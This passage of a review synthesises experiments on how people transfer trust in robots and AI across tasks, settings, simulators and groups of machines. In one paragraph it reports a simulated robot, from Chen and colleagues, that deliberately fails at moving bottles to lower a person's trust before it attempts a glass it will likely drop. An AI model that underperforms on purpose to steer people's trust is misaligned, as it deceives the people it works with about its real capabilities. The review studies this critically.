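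The second line converts the person's estimate into trust, τ(x), between 0 and 1. After each observation, μ(x) is her updated average for f(x), and v(x) is her remaining uncertainty about it. The noise term σ² allows for lucky successes and unlucky failures. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0.

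Suppose a person has no view either way about three tasks, so m(x) is 0 and her trust in each is 50 percent. Let v(x) start at 1 and σ² be 1. She then watches the robot attempt task x₁. If c is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, the model's update becomes

μ(x) = 0.564 · c · k(x, x₁) and v(x) = 1 − 0.318 · k(x, x₁)²

The constants follow from the normal distribution and the starting values. For simplicity, the example places the tasks on a line and sets M to 1, so the similarity of two tasks depends only on the distance between them.

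| Task | Position | Similarity to plastic cup | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a plastic cup (watched) | 0 | 1.00 | 67% | 33% |
| Pick up a glass cup | 0.5 | 0.78 | 63% | 37% |
| Go to the door | 1.5 | 0.11 | 52% | 48% |

A success with the plastic cup raises μ for the glass cup to 0.564 × 0.78, or 0.44, and lowers v to 0.81. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 1.81 gives 0.33, which Φ converts to 63 percent. Trust in the robot with the glass cup therefore rises by 13 points, while trust in its ability to reach the door rises by only 2.

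Similarity in this model is the same in both directions, so Soh and colleagues reproduced the effect of difficulty by giving the model different starting expectations for different tasks. Suppose the person's estimate for the glass starts at −0.5, which puts her trust in the robot to pick it up at 36 percent. If the robot picks up the plastic cup, that trust rises only to 48 percent. If it picks up the glass instead, her trust in it to pick up the plastic cup rises from 50 to 67 percent.

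### How well the models predict trust

The Gaussian process model assumes that people update their trust by Bayes' rule, a formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence. Soh and colleagues also built a neural network that learns its updating rule from people's ratings. It summarises everything the person has seen as a list of numbers, multiplies each by the matching number in a description of the task, and converts the sum to a trust value between 0 and 1. The network can reproduce ways of updating trust that don't follow Bayes' rule, but its updates are harder to interpret. Their hybrid model starts with the Gaussian process update and adds a correction from a small neural network.

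The table gives each model's average error on a trust scale from 0 to 1. In one test, the researchers held back some participants' data while training the models. In the other, they held back all ratings of one task at a time. The single-number model treats trust as the same for every task.

| Model | New people: household | New people: driving | New tasks: household | New tasks: driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
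| Single number | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Gaussian process, same starting trust for all tasks | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process, seeded with imaginary past experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The hybrid model had the lowest error in every column, but its advantage was modest. An error of 0.158 is nearly one point on the original seven-point scale, compared with about 1.1 points for the single-number model on the same test. The gap was widest for new driving tasks, at roughly a third of a point. For new people, similarity between tasks helped little on its own, and most of the Gaussian process's improvement came from the different starting expectations.

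The hybrid model's neural correction was often large even when the Bayesian update was tiny, which suggests that people's trust doesn't strictly follow Bayes' rule. But removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse, possibly because each participant had seen only two demonstrations, which gave the network little to learn from.

All the models that distinguished tasks relied on the words in each task's description, which let them make sensible guesses about new tasks. After the robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one model predicted trust of 0.86 in its ability to go to the table and 0.61 in its ability to pick up a banana. But the model also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". The words resemble those of an ordinary navigation task, and the model had no information about physical limits.

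### Skill and attitude to risk

A person may trust a robot's skill but dislike its choices. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people carry these two judgements separately from one task to another. The study recruited 400 online participants to work with a simulated drone. Half believed that another player would choose where the drone went. The main analysis of transfer covers the other 200, who knew they were working with a robot.

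The drone first searched for targets in five scenarios, each with a choice between two locations. A more skilled drone succeeded every time in clear weather and 66 percent of the time in thunderstorms. A less skilled one succeeded 66 percent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Some drones favored safe locations, while others would risk failure in order to find more targets. Participants could let the drone choose or give up three points to take control.

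They then decided whether to delegate mapping and fire-fighting tasks, without seeing the results. Mapping required the same skill in bad weather, but both locations had the same weather, so attitude to risk mattered less. Fire-fighting required a different skill but again offered a choice between safer and riskier targets.

Suppose a participant watches a skilled drone fly into a storm to look for six targets when it could have found two in clear weather. On average it will find four, so the gamble is reasonable if only the total matters. But she wants to be sure of finding at least one target. She might let the drone map terrain, where its skill in storms is useful, but take control when it has to choose which fire to fight.

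Participants' ratings fitted this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of the drone's capability changed by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting (p = 0.02). Their ratings of its attitude to risk changed by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting (p < 0.01). A smaller change means more transfer, so capability ratings transferred better to mapping and risk ratings transferred better to fire-fighting. The differences are small, and overall trust transferred about equally to both tasks.

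Attitude to risk affected whether participants delegated to a drone. The coefficients in Xie and colleagues' statistical model imply that a drone rated 0.25 higher for risk-taking had about 36 percent lower odds of being given the job by a participant who preferred the safer option, and about 73 percent higher odds with one who preferred the riskier option. A model that used only overall trust predicted these decisions less well.

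This distinction also matters when a machine learns after deployment. The scout drone stopped searching roofs because its priorities had changed, but it flew as well as before and could still recognise threats. Soldiers who rated only its skill would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Robots that plan around a person's trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can use that estimate to decide which task to attempt first. In an experiment in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object herself for no points. The team earned 1 point for each bottle the robot moved, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. There was no penalty for dropping a bottle, but the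 team would have lost 4 points if the robot had dropped the can and 9 if it had dropped the glass.

With these payoffs, a person who wants the highest score should let the robot take the glass only if she thinks it is at least 75 percent likely to succeed. At 75 percent, the expected gain of 0.75 × 3 equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 9. She can let it take the bottles no matter how little she trusts it.

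The robot could not observe trust directly, so it assigned a probability to each of seven possible levels. It revised these probabilities based on its own successes and whether the person stepped in, using a model fitted to data from 222 online participants. It then chose the order of objects with the highest expected score for the whole job, a type of planning problem called a partially observable Markov decision process. The robot usually moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass.

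Both robots succeeded every time, but teams scored higher with the robot that estimated trust. This held for 201 people who watched videos online (p = 0.006) and for 20 people who worked with a real arm (p = 0.004). People working with the real arm stepped in to take the glass 71 percent less often when the robot estimated trust. Yet average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. The robot that estimated trust seems to have done better because it left the risky objects until trust had grown.

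The robot's strategy relied on trust carrying over from an easy task to a harder one, and Soh and colleagues found that trust transfers more weakly in that direction. The strategy worked because the robot could lift the glass. A clumsy robot could gain the same trust by handling the same bottles and then break the glass.

Chen and colleagues simulated a version of that case in which the robot would drop the glass 90 percent of the time. The robot first reached for the can to gauge the person's trust. If she let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make her more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. This strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a strategy that tried to keep trust as high as possible.

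A robot that fails deliberately misleads the person, who comes to doubt that it can move bottles when it can. In the simulation this did no harm, because the model represented trust as a single number and any failure lowered it for every object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Soh's team had begun to combine their task-by-task model with the same kind of planning. Such a robot would need a way to lower trust only in its handling of the glass, and one option is to ask for help. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a robot that plans when to ask, and its estimates suggest that a request on a complex task can raise a person's trust.

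### Generalising from a chatbot's answers

People who use chatbots often judge how well a program will do one task from how it did another, because the same program can edit an essay, plan a trip and explain a tax rule. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such judgments in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions covered 79 types of task, from law to logic puzzles.

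For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. An answer about a television sitcom, for instance, is unlikely to affect what people expect on arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a 46 percent chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one.

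Because of these inferences, a more capable model can produce worse results. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. If she concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers are wrong. Bansal and colleagues' players also did worse with a more capable machine, but that machine had changed.

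Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well each model's performance matched what people would expect after seeing one answer. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user willing to delegate at 50 percent confidence, but lowest (0.379) for a user who required 99 percent. The much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392 for the more cautious user. This is weak evidence that larger models are worse for cautious users, because the gap is tiny and depends on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, and the models are now old. The evidence on how people generalise is stronger because it comes directly from people's answers.

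In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people expect a machine to struggle with whatever is hard for humans. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent of 414 school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 67 percent for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Yet for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about three percentage points.

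Experience with the machine did not always correct this assumption. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78 percent of the time on easy ones and 23 percent on hard ones. The best plan was therefore to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. With ten problems of each kind, this would get 14.4 right on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants gave it everything, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a black box.

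People also judge a machine by how human its mistakes seem. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. If asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install one, which is closer to a human mistake than recommending baby food. Trust fell 75 percent more among parents who saw the less humanlike errors, and 39 percent of them chose a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49 percent of the other group. The chatbot was accurate overall, so the strangeness of an error was a poor guide to the chatbot's quality.

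In a newer experiment, people's willingness to rely on a machine depended less on which tasks it had failed at. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

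The pattern in this experiment was easy to learn, because the errors fell at one end of the difficulty scale and participants saw the diagrams in order. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unhumanlike machine if they can tell where it fails. The bids may also be an imprecise measure. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had just seen should have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a much steeper drop than the average drop in bids. But she would write her own instructions for the tool, so she may have had other reasons to expect failure.

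Expectations can also carry over between quite different tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports what appears to be the experiment that *The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed. The simulated AI was right on 30 percent of grammar questions, 60 percent of travel plans and 90 percent of questions about images. Participants did the tasks in varying order and saw the correct answer each time. Those who ended one task with a ten-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy typically started the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

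General optimism about AI could explain part of this link. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left people's own estimates out of the analysis. Optimism can't explain that, because the order of tasks was random. The effect could lead to poor decisions. Someone who moves from images to grammar may expect too much from an AI that gets most grammar questions wrong, and in this experiment people with higher expectations were more likely to let the AI answer.

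### When machine abilities don't cluster as human ones do

Biswas and colleagues assumed that a rational person would start each task afresh. That standard is too strict if a machine that is good at one task tends to be good at others. There is some evidence that this is true of language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single general factor explained 75 percent of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar results, including an analysis in which a general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variation.

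*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also reports that scores on all the benchmarks it compared rose together, but the correlation between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions was only 0.04. That figure is uncertain because some of the paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and concluded that abilities that are correlated in people are not necessarily correlated in language models.

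A general factor describes differences between models, so even a strong one gives limited support for carrying trust in a model from one task to another. Suppose one model gets 95 percent of coding questions and 60 percent of legal questions right, while another gets 85 and 50 percent. The first model is better at both, so a firm choosing between them can reasonably use their ranking in one subject to predict their ranking in the other. But a programmer who has seen the first model get nearly all her coding questions right would be badly mistaken to expect the same accuracy on a contract.

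The problem can be worse for tasks that look alike, because people are most likely to extend their trust to a similar task, so a failure there is especially likely to surprise them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a language model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one. Vafa and colleagues found such cases in Llama-2, which, for example, kept track of players who swapped positions in a soccer match but failed on an almost identical problem.

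In terms of Soh and colleagues' model, transferred trust is justified to the extent that tasks that seem similar to the person are also similar for the machine. A person considers picking up a plastic cup similar to picking up a glass one because she does both in much the same way, but the two tasks could be very different for a robot whose camera has trouble with transparent objects. A robot that lifts a can may well manage a bottle of the same width, though, because it uses the same gripper in the same way. Soh and colleagues' experiment can't show whether participants were right to generalise, because the researchers had programmed in advance whether the robot would succeed or fail at each task.

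Learning after deployment can change which tasks are alike for the machine without changing which tasks seem alike to the person. The accountant saw small and large invoice differences as one job, so when the agent began making errors on small ones, she doubted it on both. Checking a sample of invoices with large differences would have shown her that she could still rely on the agent for those.

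## Trust carried from one environment to another

When a machine keeps the same job but moves to a new place, as when a drone that has scouted open roads starts scouting towns, the people who depend on it have to decide how much of their experience with it still applies. *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on this question, in which people worked with a robot on a virtual spaceship and then judged it in a virtual warehouse. They carried over very little of that experience. Their median trust in the warehouse was 3.40 out of 5 if the robot had worked well on the ship and 3.35 if it had made mistakes, compared with 3.30 among people who had never met the robot.

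### From a spaceship to a warehouse

In the first study, 26 people each spent three minutes on a virtual reality spaceship orbiting Mars. They marked rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover sent reports. Whenever a radioactive tube broke, they switched it off and told a robot to fix it, which it did with a welder that came out of its torso. A researcher in the next room listened to the commands in place of speech-recognition software.

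Participants then moved to the warehouse, where the same robot stood still. For each of ten tasks, they rated the robot's capability and their trust in it from 1 to 5. They also chose whether to assign the task to the robot or do it themselves. Another 25 people went straight to the warehouse.

Law and colleagues expected people who had worked with the robot to trust it more than those who had not, especially with three tasks that resembled its work on the ship: patrolling for open boxes, closing boxes with a drill and repairing broken equipment. Trust differed only for repairs, with a median of 3.5 among people who had worked with the robot and 2 among those who had not (p = 0.006). This difference remains significant after correcting for the six ratings of these three tasks.

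The researchers suggest that people from the spaceship had seen the welder, which was hidden while the robot stood in the warehouse. If so, they learned a fact about the robot's equipment without gaining any general confidence in it. The capability ratings fit this explanation poorly, because someone who finds out that a robot has a welder should also think it more capable of repairs, but the difference in ratings was not significant (p = 0.10).

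Averaging trust over all ten tasks could hide a change in one of them. If trust in repairs rose by 1.5 points and trust in the other nine tasks stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.15 points. With about 25 people in each group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in the average of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A large general rise in trust is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

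Newcomers also spent 9.5 percent of their time looking at task-related objects in the warehouse, compared with 5.2 percent for people who knew the robot (p < 0.001). They may have used the surroundings to guess what the robot could do, or just been less used to virtual reality.

### A faulty robot that recovered

Law and colleagues considered two reasons why a robot's good record on the ship had made so little difference. People may already expect robots to work, so seeing one work teaches them nothing new. Or they may return to their general expectations whenever the setting changes, whatever the robot did before. Testing a faulty robot could distinguish these explanations, because its mistakes on the ship should make people trust it less in the warehouse only if they carry their experience from one setting to the other.

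In the second study, 29 new people met a robot that the experimenter called a prototype. During the practice repair, it announced that it was going to the wrong part of the ship and then denied that the tube was damaged. Its welder also stuck for about three seconds, and it interrupted the experimenter to report that it was repairing a tube it had just fixed. In the warehouse, this group's trust did not differ significantly from that of the two groups in the first study (p = 0.35), and the researchers concluded that people had reverted to their general expectations.

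That conclusion relies heavily on a few brief errors. The robot recovered from each one during the tutorial and then worked normally for the full three minutes. The researchers collected ratings only in the warehouse, so they can't tell whether the errors had lowered anyone's trust on the ship. If the errors hadn't lowered trust there, there was no distrust to carry over. The researchers also recruited this group after the first study had ended, so random assignment could not have balanced all three groups.

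Equipment repair was again the exception. Median trust was 3 for the faulty robot, 3.5 for the working robot and 2 among people who had met neither (p = 0.015 across the three groups). People who had watched the faulty robot's welder jam still trusted it with repairs more than newcomers did, which supports the idea that they had mainly learned that the robot had a welder.

### Four pairs of tasks per person

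The third study examined whether people's trust in a robot depends on the task or on where the robot works. If it depends on the task, people should trust the robot more with jobs similar to one they have seen it do. But people may also assume that whoever put a robot in a warehouse chose one that can do warehouse work, in which case the similarity between jobs shouldn't matter.

In an online study, Law and colleagues showed 52 people a video of a robot doing one warehouse task and asked how much they would trust it with another. For example, people watched it repair equipment and then rated how much they would trust it to close boxes with a drill. Each person did this for four pairs of tasks and then rated how similar the tasks in each pair were.

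Across all participants, trust was not significantly related to similarity (p = 0.15). When the researchers plotted each person's answers separately, trust rose with similarity for 12 people, fell for 23 and showed no relation for 17. They concluded that transfer is "solely dependent on the individual's background and judgment".

Four points are too few to support this. When two sets of roughly normal scores are unrelated, a correlation calculated from four pairs is equally likely to take any value between –1 and 1. Half of people would therefore show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, by chance. If a correlation above one third counts as a rise and one below minus one third as a fall, chance would put about 17 of the 52 people in each group and about 17 in between. A split at least as uneven as 12, 23 and 17 would turn up about one time in six. People may well differ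 in how they generalise, but researchers would need many more pairs per person to show it, or a second session to see whether each person's pattern repeats.

The study also did not ask participants about their trust before they watched the videos. A participant might consider welcoming delivery staff very similar to telling them about products, yet doubt that any robot can hold a conversation. She would then report high similarity and low trust even if the video had raised her trust. Soh and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about trust before and after each demonstration. The third study did not test a change of environment, because every video and question was about the warehouse.

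The researchers also did not identify what makes individuals differ. They had data only on age and gender, and neither had a significant effect. In their more cautious conclusion, they call the individual factors "currently unknown".

These results can be reconciled with those on tasks. Soh and colleagues found that trust carries over mainly between similar tasks, and repairing equipment was the warehouse job most like the work on the ship. The other warehouse jobs differed from the ship work in both task and location, so either difference could have prevented transfer. To isolate the effect of location, a study could have the robot repair the same tubes in both places.

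### Marines who trained a ground vehicle in a game

Armed forces would benefit if trust built in a simulator carried over to real robots, because infantry units can't afford to train with the robots every day. Yurkovich (2020), a Marine Corps major, studied this in *This Is My Robot*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Forty infantry Marines played a video game featuring a small ground vehicle and then used a real one at a training site in North Carolina.

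The game had lessons on moving through hallways, searching and entering rooms, inspecting suspicious objects and crossing a courtyard. Nineteen Marines believed they were teaching the vehicle how to behave. Their version of the game showed a diagram of a neural network that changed after each attempt, and a researcher later pretended to load the results into the real vehicle. The other 21 played the same lessons to learn what the vehicle could do, and heard that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley.

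The vehicle could not actually learn or drive itself, and a hidden operator controlled it for both groups. For the Marines who thought they had trained it, he copied some of their choices from the game, such as how fast to cross the courtyard and whether to examine a cardboard box. While the vehicle searched a courtyard and a building, each Marine counted red blocks on one screen, a task that stood in for a squad leader's other duties. A second screen showed video from the vehicle.

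| Measure | Believed they trained the vehicle | Learned what it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the game | 1,150 s | 898 s |
| Chose autonomous mode over remote control | 63% | 43% |
| Trust after the live task (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Glances at the vehicle's video | 37.2 | 36.6 |

Only the time spent in the game differed significantly. The Marines who thought they were teaching the vehicle played about four minutes longer, which Yurkovich interpreted as a sign that they took the training seriously. Even this result is borderline, because the thesis reports p = 0.029 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The difference in how many chose autonomous mode could easily be chance (p = 0.167). Snow and the Marines' training schedule had kept the sample below the planned 50.

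Every Marine had to use autonomous mode. Those who asked for remote control were told the controller was broken, and Yurkovich suspected that this had lowered their trust in the vehicle. Their trust averaged 4.69, compared with 5.04 among those who got the mode they wanted, though this difference was not significant either. Fewer Marines in the group that believed it had trained the vehicle had asked for remote control, so any such effect would have favoured that group, but its trust was still no higher than the other group's.

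One possible reason is that these Marines didn't see what the vehicle had supposedly learned until it was driving through the courtyard. Yurkovich recommended showing them a virtual playback first. In Nikolaidis and Shah's drilling experiment, where cross-training did increase trust, people watched the virtual robot act on what it had learned before they worked with the real arm. The Marines also faced no consequences if the vehicle searched badly.

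The thesis can't show whether trust moved from the game to the real vehicle, because both groups played the game and rated their trust only once, after the live task. A third group that did the live task without playing the game would have shown whether the game made any difference, and a rating at the end of the game would have shown how much trust each Marine had before the live task. The thesis did test whether believing that you trained a machine makes you trust it more in the field, and found no sign that it does.

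Yurkovich describes an earlier experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder that took place entirely in simulation. Participants compared search plans from software that a person had helped to train with plans from software that had learned alone. They chose the plans from the human-trained software more often but trusted them less. Yurkovich thought their trust might have been lower because someone else had trained the software. DARPA's Squad X programme also let squad leaders tune a robot's behaviour in a simulator, but there were no data on their trust.

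Yurkovich imagined a future in which each Marine keeps a removable device that holds a robot's software. The Marine would train the software on a game console, then plug the device into a robot from a shared pool before an exercise. For this to work, the software would have to perceive a real doorway much as it had perceived the simulated one, which Yurkovich acknowledges in the thesis would be a major undertaking. Otherwise, a Marine who had learned exactly how the software behaved in the game could still be wrong about what it would do at a real door.

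### Simulated robots and real ones

Other researchers have compared people who meet a robot in simulation with people who meet it in the real world. These studies show whether the two groups trust the robot equally, but not what happens to a person's trust when they move from one setting to the other.

In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people worked with patrol robots to protect computer servers in two university buildings. The robots sent an alert when they detected a "hacker". In the real buildings, a person played the hacker. Half the participants walked between the actual rooms, while the others did the same job in an on-screen copy with the same floor plans and robot speeds. Their avatars moved at each participant's walking pace.

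Trust did not differ significantly between participants in real buildings and those in a simulation, either before the task or after any of three 15-minute sessions. Groups of 14 are too small to establish that trust was equal, and the interviews suggest that people trusted the robots for different reasons. In the real buildings, participants tended to stay in the monitoring room and preferred to see intruders for themselves. One called the robots "glorified security cameras". Participants in the simulation were more likely to patrol, treat the robots as assistants and trust them because their alerts had been accurate. The researchers who analysed the interviews knew each person's setting, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast.

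If the contrast is real, practice on screen could leave people poorly prepared for the real buildings even when trust scores match. Someone might arrive with a suitable level of trust but a plan that relies on patrolling, which is more tiring on foot. Physical demand was higher in the real buildings, while mental demand was higher in the simulation.

Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, also found no difference in trust when people met a museum service robot in person, in virtual reality or on a screen. Frederiksen (2026) did find a difference in *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI*, where 20 people followed spoken guidance from an animated robot face to connect the right wires on a wooden box. They rated the robot's trustworthiness and competence significantly lower than did people in an earlier online study,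 who had connected virtual wires (p = 0.037).

Frederiksen attributes the drop to a "reality gap", although 95 percent of the repairs succeeded. The participants came from two separate studies, however, and handling crocodile clips while talking to a robot is harder than selecting wires on a screen. The harder task may have lowered people's opinion of the guide even if they regard real and virtual machines the same way. Trust differed less in Dallas and colleagues' study, which may be because their simulation matched the real job much more closely.

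Simulation can also teach people when to doubt a machine. Dallas and colleagues cite research by Adami and colleagues on remotely operated construction robots, in which trainees in virtual reality experienced failures too dangerous to stage with real equipment. The trainees then monitored the robot more carefully. This benefit depends on the simulator including the failures that happen in the field, but experimenters sometimes leave failures out on purpose. Law and colleagues had a person interpret the spoken commands so that speech-recognition errors would not distort their results, and the Marines' hidden operator kept them from encountering mistakes that real autonomous software might have made.

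The machine's behaviour can also change when it leaves the simulator. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations when its AI agents first flew the X-62A. According to Aerospace America, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin in 2025 on agents for the same jet. These agents would learn to dodge missiles in simplified, randomised simulations and then do it in live flight. The project tested whether the machine's skill carried over, which is a separate question from whether a pilot's trust does.

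Pilots' trust in autonomy is becoming easier to measure in live flight. Highland, in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, recorded how often pilots switched the autonomy off, how much they checked on it and their mental workload, and validated these measures against conventional trust ratings. The measures don't yet distinguish justified trust from too much or too little. A pilot whose trust carried over unchanged from the simulator would overtrust an agent that flew worse in live flight.

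### From the road to the sidewalk

Studies that follow people and a machine from one real site to another are hard to find. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* (Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues, 2023) is the closest substitute, a simulator experiment in which both the surroundings and the vehicle changed. Wearing a virtual reality headset on a moving platform, 48 people rode in an automated car on the road and in a small automated vehicle on the sidewalk, three hours apart. Both vehicles drove in each person's preferred style, either cautious or assertive.

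Of the 24 people who rode in the car first, 13 said their trust had carried over to the sidewalk vehicle and four said it hadn't. The other seven gave no usable answer. One of the four considered sidewalks "too spontaneous" because of the pedestrians. Some of the 13 assumed that the same developers had built both vehicles.

The questionnaires offer less support. People who had already ridden in the car did not trust the sidewalk vehicle itself significantly more than people who started with it. Before their first sidewalk ride, participants who preferred cautious driving rated the developers' intentions higher if they had already ridden in the car (6.58 compared with 5.71, p = 0.023), but only six people in that comparison had done so. Hunter and colleagues ran 40 tests, covering five aspects of trust at four points for two driving styles, and found two significant differences, about as many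 as chance alone would produce.

A few minutes in the new vehicle affected trust more. Among people who preferred cautious driving, all five aspects of trust rose significantly between the opening briefing and the end of a practice ride on streets or sidewalks without pedestrians or other traffic. An employer who moves a robot to a new site could therefore give staff a short demonstration there, but an easy one might raise trust too far. The practice ride, for example, gave little evidence of how the vehicle would handle a crowd.

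The review *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that the range of situations a driver has experienced matters more than the hours or distance covered. A commuter who has driven 20,000 kilometres with automation on the same motorway has little evidence of how the car will behave on a narrow village street.

A machine that learns in use adds another difficulty, because it also learns from the new environment. If the scout drone moved from open country to a town and kept learning, its search pattern might change during the first week. The soldiers would then have to discount some of what they had learned about it in the countryside and on their first day in town. None of the machines in these experiments adapted to the place where people judged them.

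## Trust carried to other machines and other people

When one machine in a group fails, people tend to lose some trust in the others, even if those work perfectly. Researchers call this system-wide trust, because the person treats several machines as one unit. With component-specific trust, the person judges each machine on its own record. If one of a patrol's four scout drones learned to skip roofs, soldiers with system-wide trust might stop relying on any of them.

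### One unreliable gauge among several

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people do a tracking task in a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system rather than judge each aid separately.

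Keller and Rice also found, in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009, often cited as 2010), that an unreliable aid made people trust a reliable one less. The aids were right 100, 85 or 75 percent of the time, and participants could follow or ignore them. The evidence was largely behavioural, so it shows a loss of reliance more directly than a loss of trust as an attitude. Rice later summarised the study with other colleagues in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016).

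With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system. Someone who averaged a perfect aid and one that was right 75 percent of the time would expect each to be right 87.5 percent of the time. With one aid at 70 percent and seven perfect ones, the average is 96 percent, so the faulty aid should lower expectations only slightly if people average.

Later experiments found the effect in larger groups of aids. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges and gave people information and feedback about the aids. The information and feedback improved overall performance, but people still largely treated the aids as one. *Applying the compliance-reliance model to system-wide trust theory* describes an experiment with eight gauges, in which one aid was right 70 percent of the time and the other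 seven never failed. False alarms from the faulty aid harmed people's use of the good aids more than missed faults did, perhaps because a false alarm is harder to overlook.

System-wide trust is a mistake in these experiments because the researchers made one aid fail independently of the others. But real machines often share software. If four drones receive the same update and one starts skipping roofs, the soldiers have good reason to doubt the other three. They have much less reason to do so if each drone learns only from its own missions. People therefore need to know whether the machines learn together, which they usually can't see from the outside.

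### Four drones and a faulty one

In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) studied the same question with drones instead of gauges. Participants supervised four drones that identified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate, participants rated the others as less trustworthy, even though the others were always right. They also checked the drones' answers more often, spent longer on each check and made more mistakes. These effects appeared even when participants received information about the drones' performance.

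Shaw's drone experiment has the same design and may be the same study. Students could look at a photograph of each target for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the drone's label without looking. Students who had a faulty drone but no accuracy figures or feedback gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. Having that information improved students' ratings but not their performance.

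### Making machines easier to tell apart

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which some participants supervised four similar drones and others supervised four that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Both groups showed system-wide trust. Participants could probably see the differences but still thought of each machine as just another drone.

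Lopez and colleagues tried giving machines separate voices. In their simulated smart home, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through voice assistants. For half the students, one assistant ran every room. The others had a different named assistant with its own voice in each room. All four systems worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. The living room system then dropped to 60 percent reliability for 48 rounds, while the other three stayed perfect. The table gives average trust in each system on a scale from 0 to 100.

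| Room | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

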